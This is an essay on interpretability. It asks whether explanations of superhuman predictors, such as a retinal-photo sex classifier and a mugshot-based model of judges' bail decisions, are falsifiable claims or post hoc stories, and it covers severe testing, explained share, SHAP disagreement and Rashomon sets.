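# Explanations of superhuman predictors: testable claims or stories told afterwards

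## What an explanation of a superhuman predictor claims

A superhuman predictor is a machine-learning model that predicts an outcome better than the experts in its field can from the same input. One well-known example predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors can do little more than guess from the same photograph. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained this neural network at Google and described it in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2018. The network reached an AUC of 0.97 both in 12,026 British volunteers and in 999 patients of an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and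 1 is perfect.

An explanation of a superhuman predictor describes in human terms what the model's predictions are based on. Some explanations are scientific claims, which a further observation could show to be false. Others are post hoc stories fitted to results already seen, and nobody has named a result that would refute them. Readers often cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of explanation they have been given.

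Poplin and colleagues began to explain their network's predictions with attention maps, in which colour marks the parts of a photograph that weighed most in a prediction. They showed 100 maps for each type of prediction to three ophthalmologists, who did not know which type a map belonged to. For sex, the doctors agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 cases, the blood vessels in 71 and nonspecific features in 50. Peng (2018) wrote in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, a post on Google's research blog, that attention techniques had "opened the 'black box'". But the maps came from separate, smaller and less powerful networks, which the team used only for drawing maps. The maps therefore do not show whether the network that scored 0.97 relied on the same anatomy.

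### How a model gets past the experts

The training data recorded facts such as age and sex for each of 284,335 patients. Facts like these are outcome labels, which reflect what someone recorded or what later happened, not an expert's reading of the photograph. The network starts with random weights, 22 million of them in this case. It produces an output for a photograph, and the training procedure compares that output with the label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over all the photographs until performance on a set of held-back images stops improving. Any regularity in the pixels that goes along with the label helps reduce the error, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

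If the labels had been doctors' opinions about each patient's sex, the network would have had almost nothing to learn from. A network trained on expert diagnoses has more to learn from, and may even beat most individual experts by averaging out their mistakes, but its target is still what experts see. Outcome labels remove that limit, but they carry no information about which regularity is interesting, so the network can learn any regularity that predicts the label. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, collected the guesses then circulating among ophthalmologists about the sex result. Most concerned anatomy, such as the thickness of the optic nerve head or the geometry of the vessels. One, which they called whimsical, was that the network had picked up traces of mascara.

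Models trained on outcome labels are not always superhuman. Poplin and colleagues used a neural network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Combining the two still gave 0.72.

When a model does only what experts already do, an expert can check an explanation by recognising it. Poplin and colleagues called it encouraging that their maps for blood pressure highlighted vessels, and it was, because doctors know that high pressure leaves marks there. Recognition cannot confirm an explanation of how the network predicts sex. If doctors recognise the feature, they already had it available and were still guessing patients' sex, so the signal that lifts the network to 0.97 must lie at least partly elsewhere. If they do not recognise it, they have no experience with which to vouch for it.

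Dieck and colleagues came close to measuring how much is left out of an explanation based on features people can recognise. They trained their own network, which classified 82.9% of photographs correctly, and identified a feature people could look for, the angle between certain vessels as they leave the optic disc. In an online quiz, participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and took a test on 50 more. They averaged 54%, with the best near 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The average was further above chance than luck would explain, but this was only a small part of the network's advantage over chance. Some of the shortfall may be because angles are hard to judge by eye. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network also uses features that remain unknown.

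### Three claims that share a sentence

"The network tells sex from the angle of the vessels" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

As a claim about the model, the explanation means that the network's output depends on the vessel angle. One can test this by changing only the angle in a photograph and recording what happens to the output. The test requires access to the model but no knowledge of eyes. Dieck and colleagues ran a coarser test, sliding grey squares across 120 photographs and recording how the classification score changed. In 80% of the photographs, the score responded strongly around the optic disc. A square over the disc hides the vessel angles, but also the disc's shape, its colour and anything else there. The result therefore supports the claim that the output depends on something near the disc, but does not show that it depends on the angle.

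An association claim is that the angle, measured by a person with a protractor, differs between men and women, regardless of how the network works. The evidence is a set of measurements, preferably on people whose photographs were not used to come up with the angle. Dieck and colleagues found a significant correlation, but they had noticed the vessels while looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score. Any feature the network uses will stand out more in such a selection than in eyes generally.

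The mechanism claim is about what causes the difference. One account, which Dieck and colleagues trace to earlier magnetic resonance imaging work, is that women's eyeballs are shaped more like rugby balls, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. To support this account, researchers would need to measure eye shape and vessel angle in the same people and find some evidence that the shape determines the angle. If the account is right, men and women with eyes of the same shape should differ little in the angle.

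A model claim can be true when a related association claim is false, and vice versa. The grey squares also produced a response at the centre of the macula, the region of sharpest vision, in about half the photographs. Dieck and colleagues guessed that the clue might be the macula's size, ovality or distance from the optic disc, but when they drew boxes by hand on 15,000 photographs, the measurements for men and women largely overlapped. This undermined their association claims but not the model claim that the macula matters to the output. Another group had reported that the colour around the optic disc differs between the sexes. Dieck and colleagues found no such difference, which they attributed to their image processing, because it evens out colour before a photograph reaches the network. The association may well hold in unprocessed photographs, even though this network could make little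 use of it.

Much published work on explaining AI supports only the model claim. According to the glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), "explanation" in that field generally means understanding how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. Del Giudice (2024) coined the term "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy" for the slide from one to the other, in which people use prediction-optimised models to explain things without regard to the trade-offs. Such models are often deliberately biased and unrealistic, because a biased model can predict new cases better than one that fits every detail of its training data. If two retinal features carry the same information, a training method that penalises complexity may keep one and drop the other because of the penalty, so the feature it keeps is not necessarily the cause.

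### Where explanations come from

Four families of tools supply most candidate explanations.

Saliency maps colour each part of an input by how much it contributes to the output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover regions of the input to see how the output changes, while attention maps use the weights that the network has learned to place on each region. Viewers can see which parts of the input matter, but they have to interpret for themselves what the network is responding to there.

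Attribution scores assign each input a share of the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. It credits each input with the average change in output from adding that input, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The shares sum exactly to the difference, which makes them seem complete, but they describe only the model's calculation.

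Morphing uses a generative model to change an input step by step so that the predicted risk rises or falls. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes how researchers turned a low-risk patient's electrocardiogram into a high-risk version of the same trace. The viewer sees how the shape changes as well as where. But the generative model may alter several things at once, and someone still has to decide which of them to name.

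Researchers can also extract features from inside the model. They record the activity of its units and often train a second network to break that activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a human guess about what those inputs have in common.

With all four, a person looks at the tool's output and describes what it shows. Later writers tend to overlook that step. Dieck and colleagues describe the published maps for sex as highlighting nothing specific except the optic disc and the fovea, the centre of the macula, although the ophthalmologists in the preprint had ticked vessels in 71 of 100 maps. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model*, a more recent paper, says Poplin and colleagues "demonstrated" that such models focus mainly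 on the vessels and the optic disc, though it adds that saliency maps are insufficient for clinical decisions and that no causal link between image features and outcomes has yet been established.

### Claims that could fail

Karl Popper wanted to know what separates Einstein's physics from Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), his answer was falsifiability. Followers of Marx and Freud could explain anything that happened because they could always adjust the explanation afterwards, while relativity theory committed its supporters to specific predictions that could have turned out false.

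The retinal maps do poorly by this standard. For systolic blood pressure, the ophthalmologists found vessels highlighted in 98 of 100 maps, and Poplin and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was responding to the vascular system. For diastolic pressure, the ophthalmologists found nonspecific features in 97 maps and vessels in only 29, and for body mass index, nonspecific features in 99 and vessels in one. Poplin and colleagues suggested that the signal for these might be spread more diffusely through the image. That may be true, but if vessels on the map count as a vascular signal and their absence counts as a diffuse one, any map would fit one of the two explanations. The diffuse explanation becomes a testable claim once someone derives a specific prediction from it, for example that covering any one small region will barely change the network's accuracy.

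Dieck and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different hypothesis. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off at random, which leaves a patchwork of cells that might be visible in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should not have classified their retinal photographs as female. It classified 33 of 36 as female, and the team gave up the hypothesis. They had rejected a model claim, about what the network relied on. The photographs don't show whether the retinas of women with two X chromosomes contain a visible patchwork.

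Falsifiability is a weak requirement, since a falsifiable claim may face only tests it was bound to pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a stricter requirement on Popper's idea. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she defines a claim as severely tested to the extent that it passes "a test that probably would have found flaws, were they present". The data must agree with the claim, and they must be data that would probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Suppose the Turner photographs had been classified as male. The patchwork hypothesis would have passed, but the test would not have been very severe, because any other peculiarity of those eyes might have had the same effect.

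The severity of a test depends on the whole procedure, including the parts that go unreported. If a researcher measures twenty independent features of the retina, none of which differs between the sexes, and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If the researcher then reports only a significant feature, the paper looks the same as if no other feature had been tested, in which case the chance of a false positive would have been 5%. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo's more recent statement of the view, argues that data dredging and cherry-picking often lead people to infer a genuine effect in error, so the resulting claim has passed no severe test even though the data fit it.

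### Predicted or accommodated

An explanation of a model almost always starts from results that someone has already seen. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether this counts against an explanation. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successful predictions impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds behind it, and that those grounds are what make it credible.

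A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why people find Whewell's view attractive. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip, and Maher's reason is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads, and the two forecasts for the hundredth then seem about equally good. Lange thinks the difference depends on whether the parts of the hypothesis are connected, so that success with some of them supports the rest. Many explanations of predictors lack this connection. For example, "the optic disc, the vessels and perhaps the colour"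 is a list, and confirming one item doesn't support the others.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the risk in fitting a theory to data already in hand is overfitting, which means following the accidents of a data set along with its real pattern. In their example, a scientist named Penny forms a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while another, Annie, has all the data before she starts. Who predicted what makes no difference if the two arrive at the same theory, or if their theories differ but can be scored directly for fit and simplicity. Hirotugu Akaike's score, for instance, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. When an onlooker cannot make that comparison, Penny's success is evidence that she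 did not overfit, and Annie has no equivalent evidence.

Explanations in words nearly always fall under this last case. Nobody can count the adjustable parameters in "the network uses the optic disc and the vessels", or see how many other explanations were tried first. So a correct prediction is good evidence that the explanation captures something beyond the results that inspired it.

It matters whether anyone used the data to build the explanation, but Mill and Keynes were right that the date of the data makes no difference in itself. An archive of retinal photographs from 2010 can test an explanation from 2026, provided that nobody drew on it while forming the explanation. Data used to form a claim can also support it strongly. In Mayo's example, the average test score of a class is computed from the scores, so it fits them by construction, yet it could hardly have fitted them if it were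 wrong. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that when a hypothesis was designed to fit existing data, nobody can have doctored the data to suit the hypothesis. He regards this as compatible with the advantages of prediction. Hospital records that predate every theory about a model offer this protection against fraud, but honest overfitting is the more common danger with explanations of predictors.

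### Doing without an explanation

Some researchers would rather test the predictor than explain it. Afroogh and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations, which substitute a simpler model or a set of importance scores for the original model, are a poor basis for trust. They reason that if the substitute matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box, so the substitute either differs from it or is of unknown fidelity. They prefer verification, in which qualified experts check predictions against real-world outcomes under agreed protocols, and people rely on the system because of its record. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the electrocardiogram study, told Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all", since doctors can use its output to choose whom to test further.

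The argument seems right for that kind of use. If a screening tool has found the right patients in several hospitals, that record justifies using it there, and a plausible story about vessels adds no further evidence. But the argument from fidelity proves less than it appears to, because a partial explanation doesn't have to describe the whole network. "The output rises as this angle narrows" can be true and testable even if most of the network is not understood. Afroogh and colleagues argue mainly against explanations meant to win users' trust, and they still see a role for technical analysis of models.

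The case for explanation is that once a feature has been named, clinics without the software can measure it, teachers can show it to students, and biologists can study what produces it and whether it changes with age or treatment. A validated predictor alone allows none of this, and its accuracy is established only for people and cameras like those in the validation. If the network had been responding to mascara, it might still have had a high AUC in every clinic where women wear it, and further testing in those clinics would have revealed nothing about the retina.

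## Writing the explanation as a claim that could be wrong

"The network attends to the optic disc" is the kind of sentence that people write after looking at attention maps. It is hard to think of a measurement that would contradict it, because every eye has an optic disc and there is always something there for a network to use. A testable version might read as follows, with numbers made up for the illustration:

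> In adults aged 40 to 70 without eye disease, the angle between the upper and lower main arteries is on average at least five degrees narrower in women than in men. The angle is measured on the photograph at a fixed distance from the centre of the optic disc. Photographs with narrower angles get more strongly "female" scores from the network. The angle helps distinguish the sexes even after accounting for age and the colour around the disc, and by itself it achieves at least a quarter of the network's above-chance performance. The claim is wrong if, in 2,000 new people, the average difference is smaller than five degrees, the angle is unrelated to the scores, it adds nothing to age and colour, or it achieves less than a quarter of the network's above-chance performance.

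Unlike the vague sentence, which named a place, the new one names an angle that a person can measure with a protractor and without the network. A feature that people could read only from the network's output would agree with the network whatever the eyes looked like. Two readers should also get about the same angle, and neither should know the patient's sex or score.

The new version also includes a direction and a minimum size. A saliency map doesn't give a direction. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. The map may highlight the whiskers, but it doesn't show whether longer whiskers would make a cat look more or less like a dog. The claim needs a minimum size because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

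The claim specifies a population so that a defender can't dismiss a failed test by saying it used the wrong patients. It lists known markers to guard against rediscovering one of them. For example, if the women in a sample are older than the men, anything that changes with age will separate the sexes, and the angle might only be an indirect measure of age. The list includes colour because another group had already reported that it differs between the sexes.

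The last two parts of the claim are the share of the network's performance it explains and the result that would refute it. Without a share, a small true effect can pass for the whole explanation. In the quiz that Dieck and colleagues ran, people who judged the vessel angle did far worse than the network. That result is compatible with the network using the angle, but hard to reconcile with the angle being how the network does it. Before they see the data, the researchers have to name a result that they would accept as refuting their claim. To make such a result possible, they can add a kind of photograph on which the network should do badly if they are right.

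### The explained share

The explained share is the part of a model's above-chance performance that the named feature reaches by itself:

explained share = (feature AUC − 0.5) / (model AUC − 0.5)

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 and a hand-measured feature, used alone, has an AUC of 0.65. The feature's share of the model's AUC above 0.5 is 0.15 / 0.30, or 50%. The retinal network has an AUC of 0.97, so an angle would need an AUC of about 0.62 to reach a share of a quarter.

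The measure is rough, mainly because AUCs are not additive. Suppose a second feature also has an AUC of 0.65, and so also a share of 50%. If the two features carry the same information, using both still gives an AUC of 0.65 and a joint share of 50%. If they are independent within each group, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, the best combination has an AUC of about 0.71 and a joint share of 69%. The joint share is below 100% because AUC counts correctly ordered pairs of cases, and the second feature correctly orders many pairs that the first had already ordered correctly. A feature can also matter more in combination than its own share suggests. For example, the width of a vessel might predict nothing until one also knows the size of the eye, so its own share would be zero.

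A high share also doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because the feature might predict the outcome in a way that the model never found. It therefore helps to run a second test that predicts the outcome from the feature and the model's score together. If the model had picked up only the feature, its score would add nothing once the feature is known. If the score still improves the prediction, that refutes the claim that the model merely measures the feature, but not a claim that the feature makes up a quarter of the signal, which already attributes the rest to something else.

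### Judges and mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan took an explanation through most of these steps. Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The two economists collected court records and mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results on 9,604 others. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, then found qualitatively similar results in them.

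A neural network that received only the pixels of the mugshot predicted the judge's decision with an AUC of 0.625. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall, and the quarter of defendants with the network's highest scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. When Ludwig and Mullainathan added the charge, prior record, age and sex, the AUC rose to 0.780. They compared the two models using the formula above, by which the face accounts for 0.125 / 0.280, or 44.6%, of the predictable part of the decision.

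The label here is a judge's decision, so an explanation of the network's scores may show what sways judges, but it doesn't directly show who is dangerous. Ludwig and Mullainathan make this point to distinguish their work from phrenology. They also asked whether judges might be reading the face as a fair sign of risk. For that to account for the jailing pattern, the chance of rearrest would have to rise 1.14 times as much as the score. Among released defendants, it rose 0.61 times as much. They tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, and the police who make the arrests may react to faces too.

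Whether this network is superhuman depends on which people we compare it with. Lay people were right 51.4% of the time when they saw two mugshots, matched for sex, race and age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society did about as well as the network on the 360 cases they judged, with an AUC of 0.572 against its 0.576. But combining their guesses with the network's scores raised the AUC to 0.607, so the scores contained information that the guesses did not.

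Psychologists also had not already described most of it. Age, sex, race, skin tone, the lay guesses and four impressions known to affect how people treat one another (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) together accounted for 22% of the variation in the scores.

Ludwig and Mullainathan used morphing to find out what else was there. They trained a generative adversarial network on the mugshots. In this kind of model, one network generates faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Starting from a generated face, they moved gradually in the direction that raised the predicted chance of jail. They kept to faces the generator could produce, because changing pixels freely would also have moved the prediction but the result would have stopped looking like a face. In one of their pairs, the predicted chance of jail is 13% for one version of a generated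 man's face and 41% for the other. They first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For the jail predictions, 54 participants each saw 50 pairs of morphed faces and guessed which defendant would be jailed. They earned money for correct answers and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy rose from little better than chance to 67% after 30 pairs. They then described in their own words what differed within the pairs. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions and found that nearly 40% of the participants had named how well-groomed the defendant looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately stayed out of this step because a researcher who stares at morphs may project ideas onto them, as people do with inkblots.

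At this point "well-groomed" was only a name for something that people saw in artificial pictures. In the test, a separate group of 343 people rated more than 32,000 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. If the people who named the pattern had imagined it, these ratings would have been unrelated to the network's scores. Defendants rated one standard deviation better groomed had a predicted chance of jail 1.7 percentage points lower, and judges jailed them 2.0 points less often.

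To look for another feature, the economists paired jailed defendants with released ones who had the same grooming and skin tone, trained a new predictor on these pairs and used it to morph faces. They showed the morphed faces to 52 new participants, and about 22% of the comments were about how heavy or full the faces looked. Raters then scored real photographs for this feature. A one standard deviation increase in heaviness was associated with a predicted chance of jail 2.2 percentage points lower and an actual rate 2.8 points lower.

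### How much the two names capture

Ludwig and Mullainathan report how well each feature, used alone, predicts the judges' decisions. They give the AUC and R², the proportion of variation in the decisions that a predictor accounts for. Dividing each feature's figures by those for the mugshot network gives the shares.

| Predictor | AUC | Explained share | R² | Share of the network's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
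| Mugshot network | 0.625 | 100% | 0.0331 | 100% |
| Heavy-faced | 0.544 | 35% | 0.0042 | 13% |
| Well-groomed | 0.531 | 25% | 0.0021 | 6% |
| Both features | 0.553 | 42% | 0.0061 | 18% |

Measured by AUC, the two features' separate shares add up to 60%, but together the features reach only 42%. Measured by R², they reach 18% together. Both figures are correct. They differ because, for weak predictors like these, AUC above chance grows in proportion to the distance between the two groups, while R² grows with the square of that distance (0.42 squared is about 0.18). Anyone who states a share in a claim should name the measure, because otherwise a critic and a defender could each pick the figure they prefer.

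The network's score still predicts jail when the regression includes the known features. When the score is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.70, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the predicted chance of jail goes with a rise of about 7 points in the actual rate. Adding the known features and the lay guesses lowers the coefficient to 0.62, and also adding grooming and heaviness lowers it to 0.58, so most of what the network found in faces has not yet been identified.

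Poor measurement could produce the same result, because a score will seem to contain something extra if the raters recorded the feature badly. The raters did disagree a lot about grooming, and two raters' scores for the same picture had a correlation of only 0.14. But the data used for these results had about eleven ratings per picture, and the standard formula for averaged ratings (Spearman–Brown) gives their average a reliability of about 0.64. Correcting for that would raise the R² of grooming from 0.0021 to roughly 0.0033, which is still only a tenth of the network's R², so noise in the ratings explains some of the gap but not most of it.

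The two features also differ in the regressions. Grooming adds almost nothing once heaviness and the known markers are in the model, and the AUC is 0.601 with or without it. Participants named grooming most readily, but it adds less to existing knowledge than heaviness does. Heaviness does add something, but it keeps about half of its association with the decisions even when the network's score is in the regression. Part of its predictive value therefore comes from information the network had not picked up, so 35% overstates its share of the network's signal.

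Ludwig and Mullainathan distinguish generating a hypothesis from testing one, and they offer the two features as ideas that deserve a causal test. Their account has nearly all the parts of a testable claim: rated features, a direction, a size, a population (people arrested in one county), and a list of known markers. However, they do not say what result would make them give up a feature.

### What other standards would reject

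In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object to explanations that rely on how convincing a picture looks. They cite work in which researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. Such maps cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to quantify their methods, compare them with a baseline, and test with human subjects whether an explanation helps people understand the model. The study in which 54 participants learned to predict the network's choices is a test of that last kind.

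They also show how to sharpen a hypothesis in stages, using the example of neurons that respond to one particular feature. The first version is that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network works, which nobody can test because it's unclear what would count as evidence against it. The next version predicts that such neurons exist. That could be false, but confirming it would mean little. Researchers once found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when others later switched it off, the network's ability to judge tone hardly declined. A better version predicts that switching the neurons off will lower accuracy. The best version predicts that, on inputs containing a neuron's feature, the loss will be proportional to how selective the neuron is, and compares this with a rival account in which the feature is spread over many neurons.

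Leavitt and Morcos would reject "the network attends to the optic disc" at the first stage. They would probably accept the rated mugshots as a fair test but ask for more, because they consider predictions about the effects of altering the network stronger than correlations. Their standard applies to claims about the model, so a hypothesis could pass every stage without settling whether the feature has anything to do with eyes or judges.

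One framework in computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images by computer, treats an explanation as a hypothesis that further experiments can check. Ruhr-University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) presented it as deductive reasoning, and Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, set out the steps. A laboratory takes a numbered tissue sample and makes an image of it. From the image, the network produces a label, such as "cancerous", and an intermediate output that people can look at, usually a heat map. The explanation is a separate hypothesis that connects the map to the physical sample, for example that bright areas contain tumour. Researchers then go back to the same piece of tissue and either stain it for proteins that tumours make, or cut out the bright areas and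 look for cancer mutations. If these experiments find no tumour in the bright areas, the hypothesis is false, and both the map and the network come into doubt.

In the Bochum group's own demonstration, the network worked from infrared microscope images, and staining provided the independent check. Boge and Mosig reject the common practice of letting an expert decide whether a heat map looks right, because no other science treats expert judgement as the final arbiter. They would also have to reject any explanation that nobody can trace back to the sample. When Dieck and colleagues slid grey squares over retinal photographs, their test used only the photographs. Strictly speaking, the grooming ratings also relied only on images, because the raters looked at the same mugshots as the network and nobody went back to the defendants.

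The requirement is a good one, but it is easiest to meet when experts already know the feature the network is using, which is also when it is least needed. Pathologists have stains for tumour because they already know what tumour is. If a network predicts something that no pathologist can see in the tissue, there may be no stain for the feature it uses, and somebody first has to work out what to measure. Boge and Mosig found that even in the easier cases, researchers had seldom run the tests their explanations allowed.

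*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. It holds that a good theory must agree with everything observed, which van Fraassen calls empirical adequacy, but need not be true about what lies behind the observations. The paper applies this to a fixed black-box model, whose "theory" is a simpler, readable model that must reproduce its output on every recorded input. One mismatch makes the theory inadequate, and its maintainers must then repair it by a procedure they have published beforehand and record the repair.

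The demonstration uses a small network that sorts abalones, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes from seven measurements. The theory consists of rules that each set limits on up to three measurements. After 4,177 snails, the theory had 20 rules, and 187 of the snails (4.5%) had required a change to the rules.

Most existing simplified models fail this standard because their makers tolerate some disagreement with the original. "The output rises as the angle narrows" would also fail, since it does not give the exact output for any photograph. The standard is lenient in other ways. Müller and colleagues make no claim about how the network actually reaches its outputs or about inputs it has not yet received, and a theory that its supporters repair after every failure can survive any observation, which is what Popper disliked in Freud's followers. The public record of repairs partly makes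 up for this. Each new snail tests the rules as they stood before it arrived, so a reader can see how often they failed. But nobody can test the rules on snails alone, because finding out which rules apply to a new snail requires first running the network many times on altered versions of the snail's measurements to see which measurements affect the output.

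## How many explanations fit the same model

A claim about the angle between two retinal arteries can specify its feature, direction and size, pass a fair test and still be wrong, because a different explanation would have passed the same test. This can happen in two ways. Several explanations may fit one model, so people who study the same network describe it differently. Or several models may predict the same data about equally well using different features, so the explanation depends on which model the researchers happened to train. Researchers call the set of all models that predict the same data about equally well the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. To define the set, they choose a tolerance and include every model whose error is within that tolerance of the best model's error.

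### Two angles that move together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the angle between the main veins and the angle between the main arteries have a correlation of 0.99 in ordinary eyes. Each angle is expressed as the number of standard deviations by which it is narrower than average, so an average eye has 0 on both. An artery model outputs the artery angle as its "female" score, a vein model outputs the vein angle, and a third model outputs the average of the two. The artery and vein scores have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and above 0.997 with the average, so whatever one model predicts in ordinary eyes, the others predict nearly as well.

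Now take an eye whose arteries are 2.0 standard deviations narrower than average and whose veins are 1.9 narrower.

| Model | Score for this eye | Credit to artery angle | Credit to vein angle | Score if the veins were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artery | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Vein | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Average | 1.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The credits are SHAP values. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, each one equals the input's weight times its distance from the average. The scores are almost the same, but the credits contradict one another. The last column describes an eye for which the models would give different predictions, but the data contain no such eye. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the two angles has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A difference of 2 is therefore about fourteen standard deviations from the average, and a million more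 ordinary photographs would not include one. Researchers would need to find people whose two angles differ widely, perhaps because of a disease that displaces only the veins, or alter the photographs.

In the same example, one model can also have two explanations. Calculating SHAP values requires a rule for replacing an input that has been left out. One version draws the replacement from the whole population, which gives the artery model the credits in the table, 2.0 for the arteries and 0 for the veins. Another uses the value expected from the remaining inputs. Because the veins reveal the arteries, this version gives the arteries about 1.06 and the veins about 0.94, although the model never reads the vein angle. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows which inputs the model reads, while the second shows which inputs carry the information it uses.

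*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that methods that credit features one at a time fail if even one group of features is correlated, and recommends crediting groups instead. In the example, the two angles together receive 2.0, 1.9 or 1.95, which removes the contradiction but no longer shows which angle matters.

### Accurate models with different explanations

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens with real data by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets. On average, 68.3% of the test cases got the same class from all five models. For those cases, the study ranked the features by SHAP value and compared the rankings of each pair of models. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In data on income, for people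 whom both models put in the same income group, SHAP attributed a tree-based model's predictions mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression's predictions mainly to education, sex and age.

These models can have different SHAP values because they agreed only on the class, and only for cases in the data. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, but SHAP also runs each model on artificial mixtures of cases, where the models can differ, much as the artery and vein models differ on eyes that nobody has photographed. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same values under the same version of SHAP.

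The 35.4% figure is rough. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, so some of the disagreement may come from the algorithms. The models also differed in average accuracy, from 79.2% for the regression to 82.7% for the best tree-based model. Superhuman predictors are usually neural networks, so a smaller comparison between pairs of neural networks is more relevant. The rankings from paired networks had an average correlation of 0.55, and 34.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Researchers who train the same kind of network twice can therefore get different explanations.

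### Attribution methods on a single model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to the same models of tables, text and images. One model was a network that predicted a defendant's risk score for reoffending from seven facts about them. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated for some defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often met such disagreements. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

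*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline (the reference input they compare the case with), the same rule for replacing missing inputs, and the same way of altering the input. The two versions of SHAP in the angle example do not meet this condition. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help a reader who takes each one as a measure of "what matters to the model".

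Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is right, because researchers can increase it through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that these methods agree about it more.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions reveal how a model behaves even when there is no disagreement to settle. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the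 baseline to the case.

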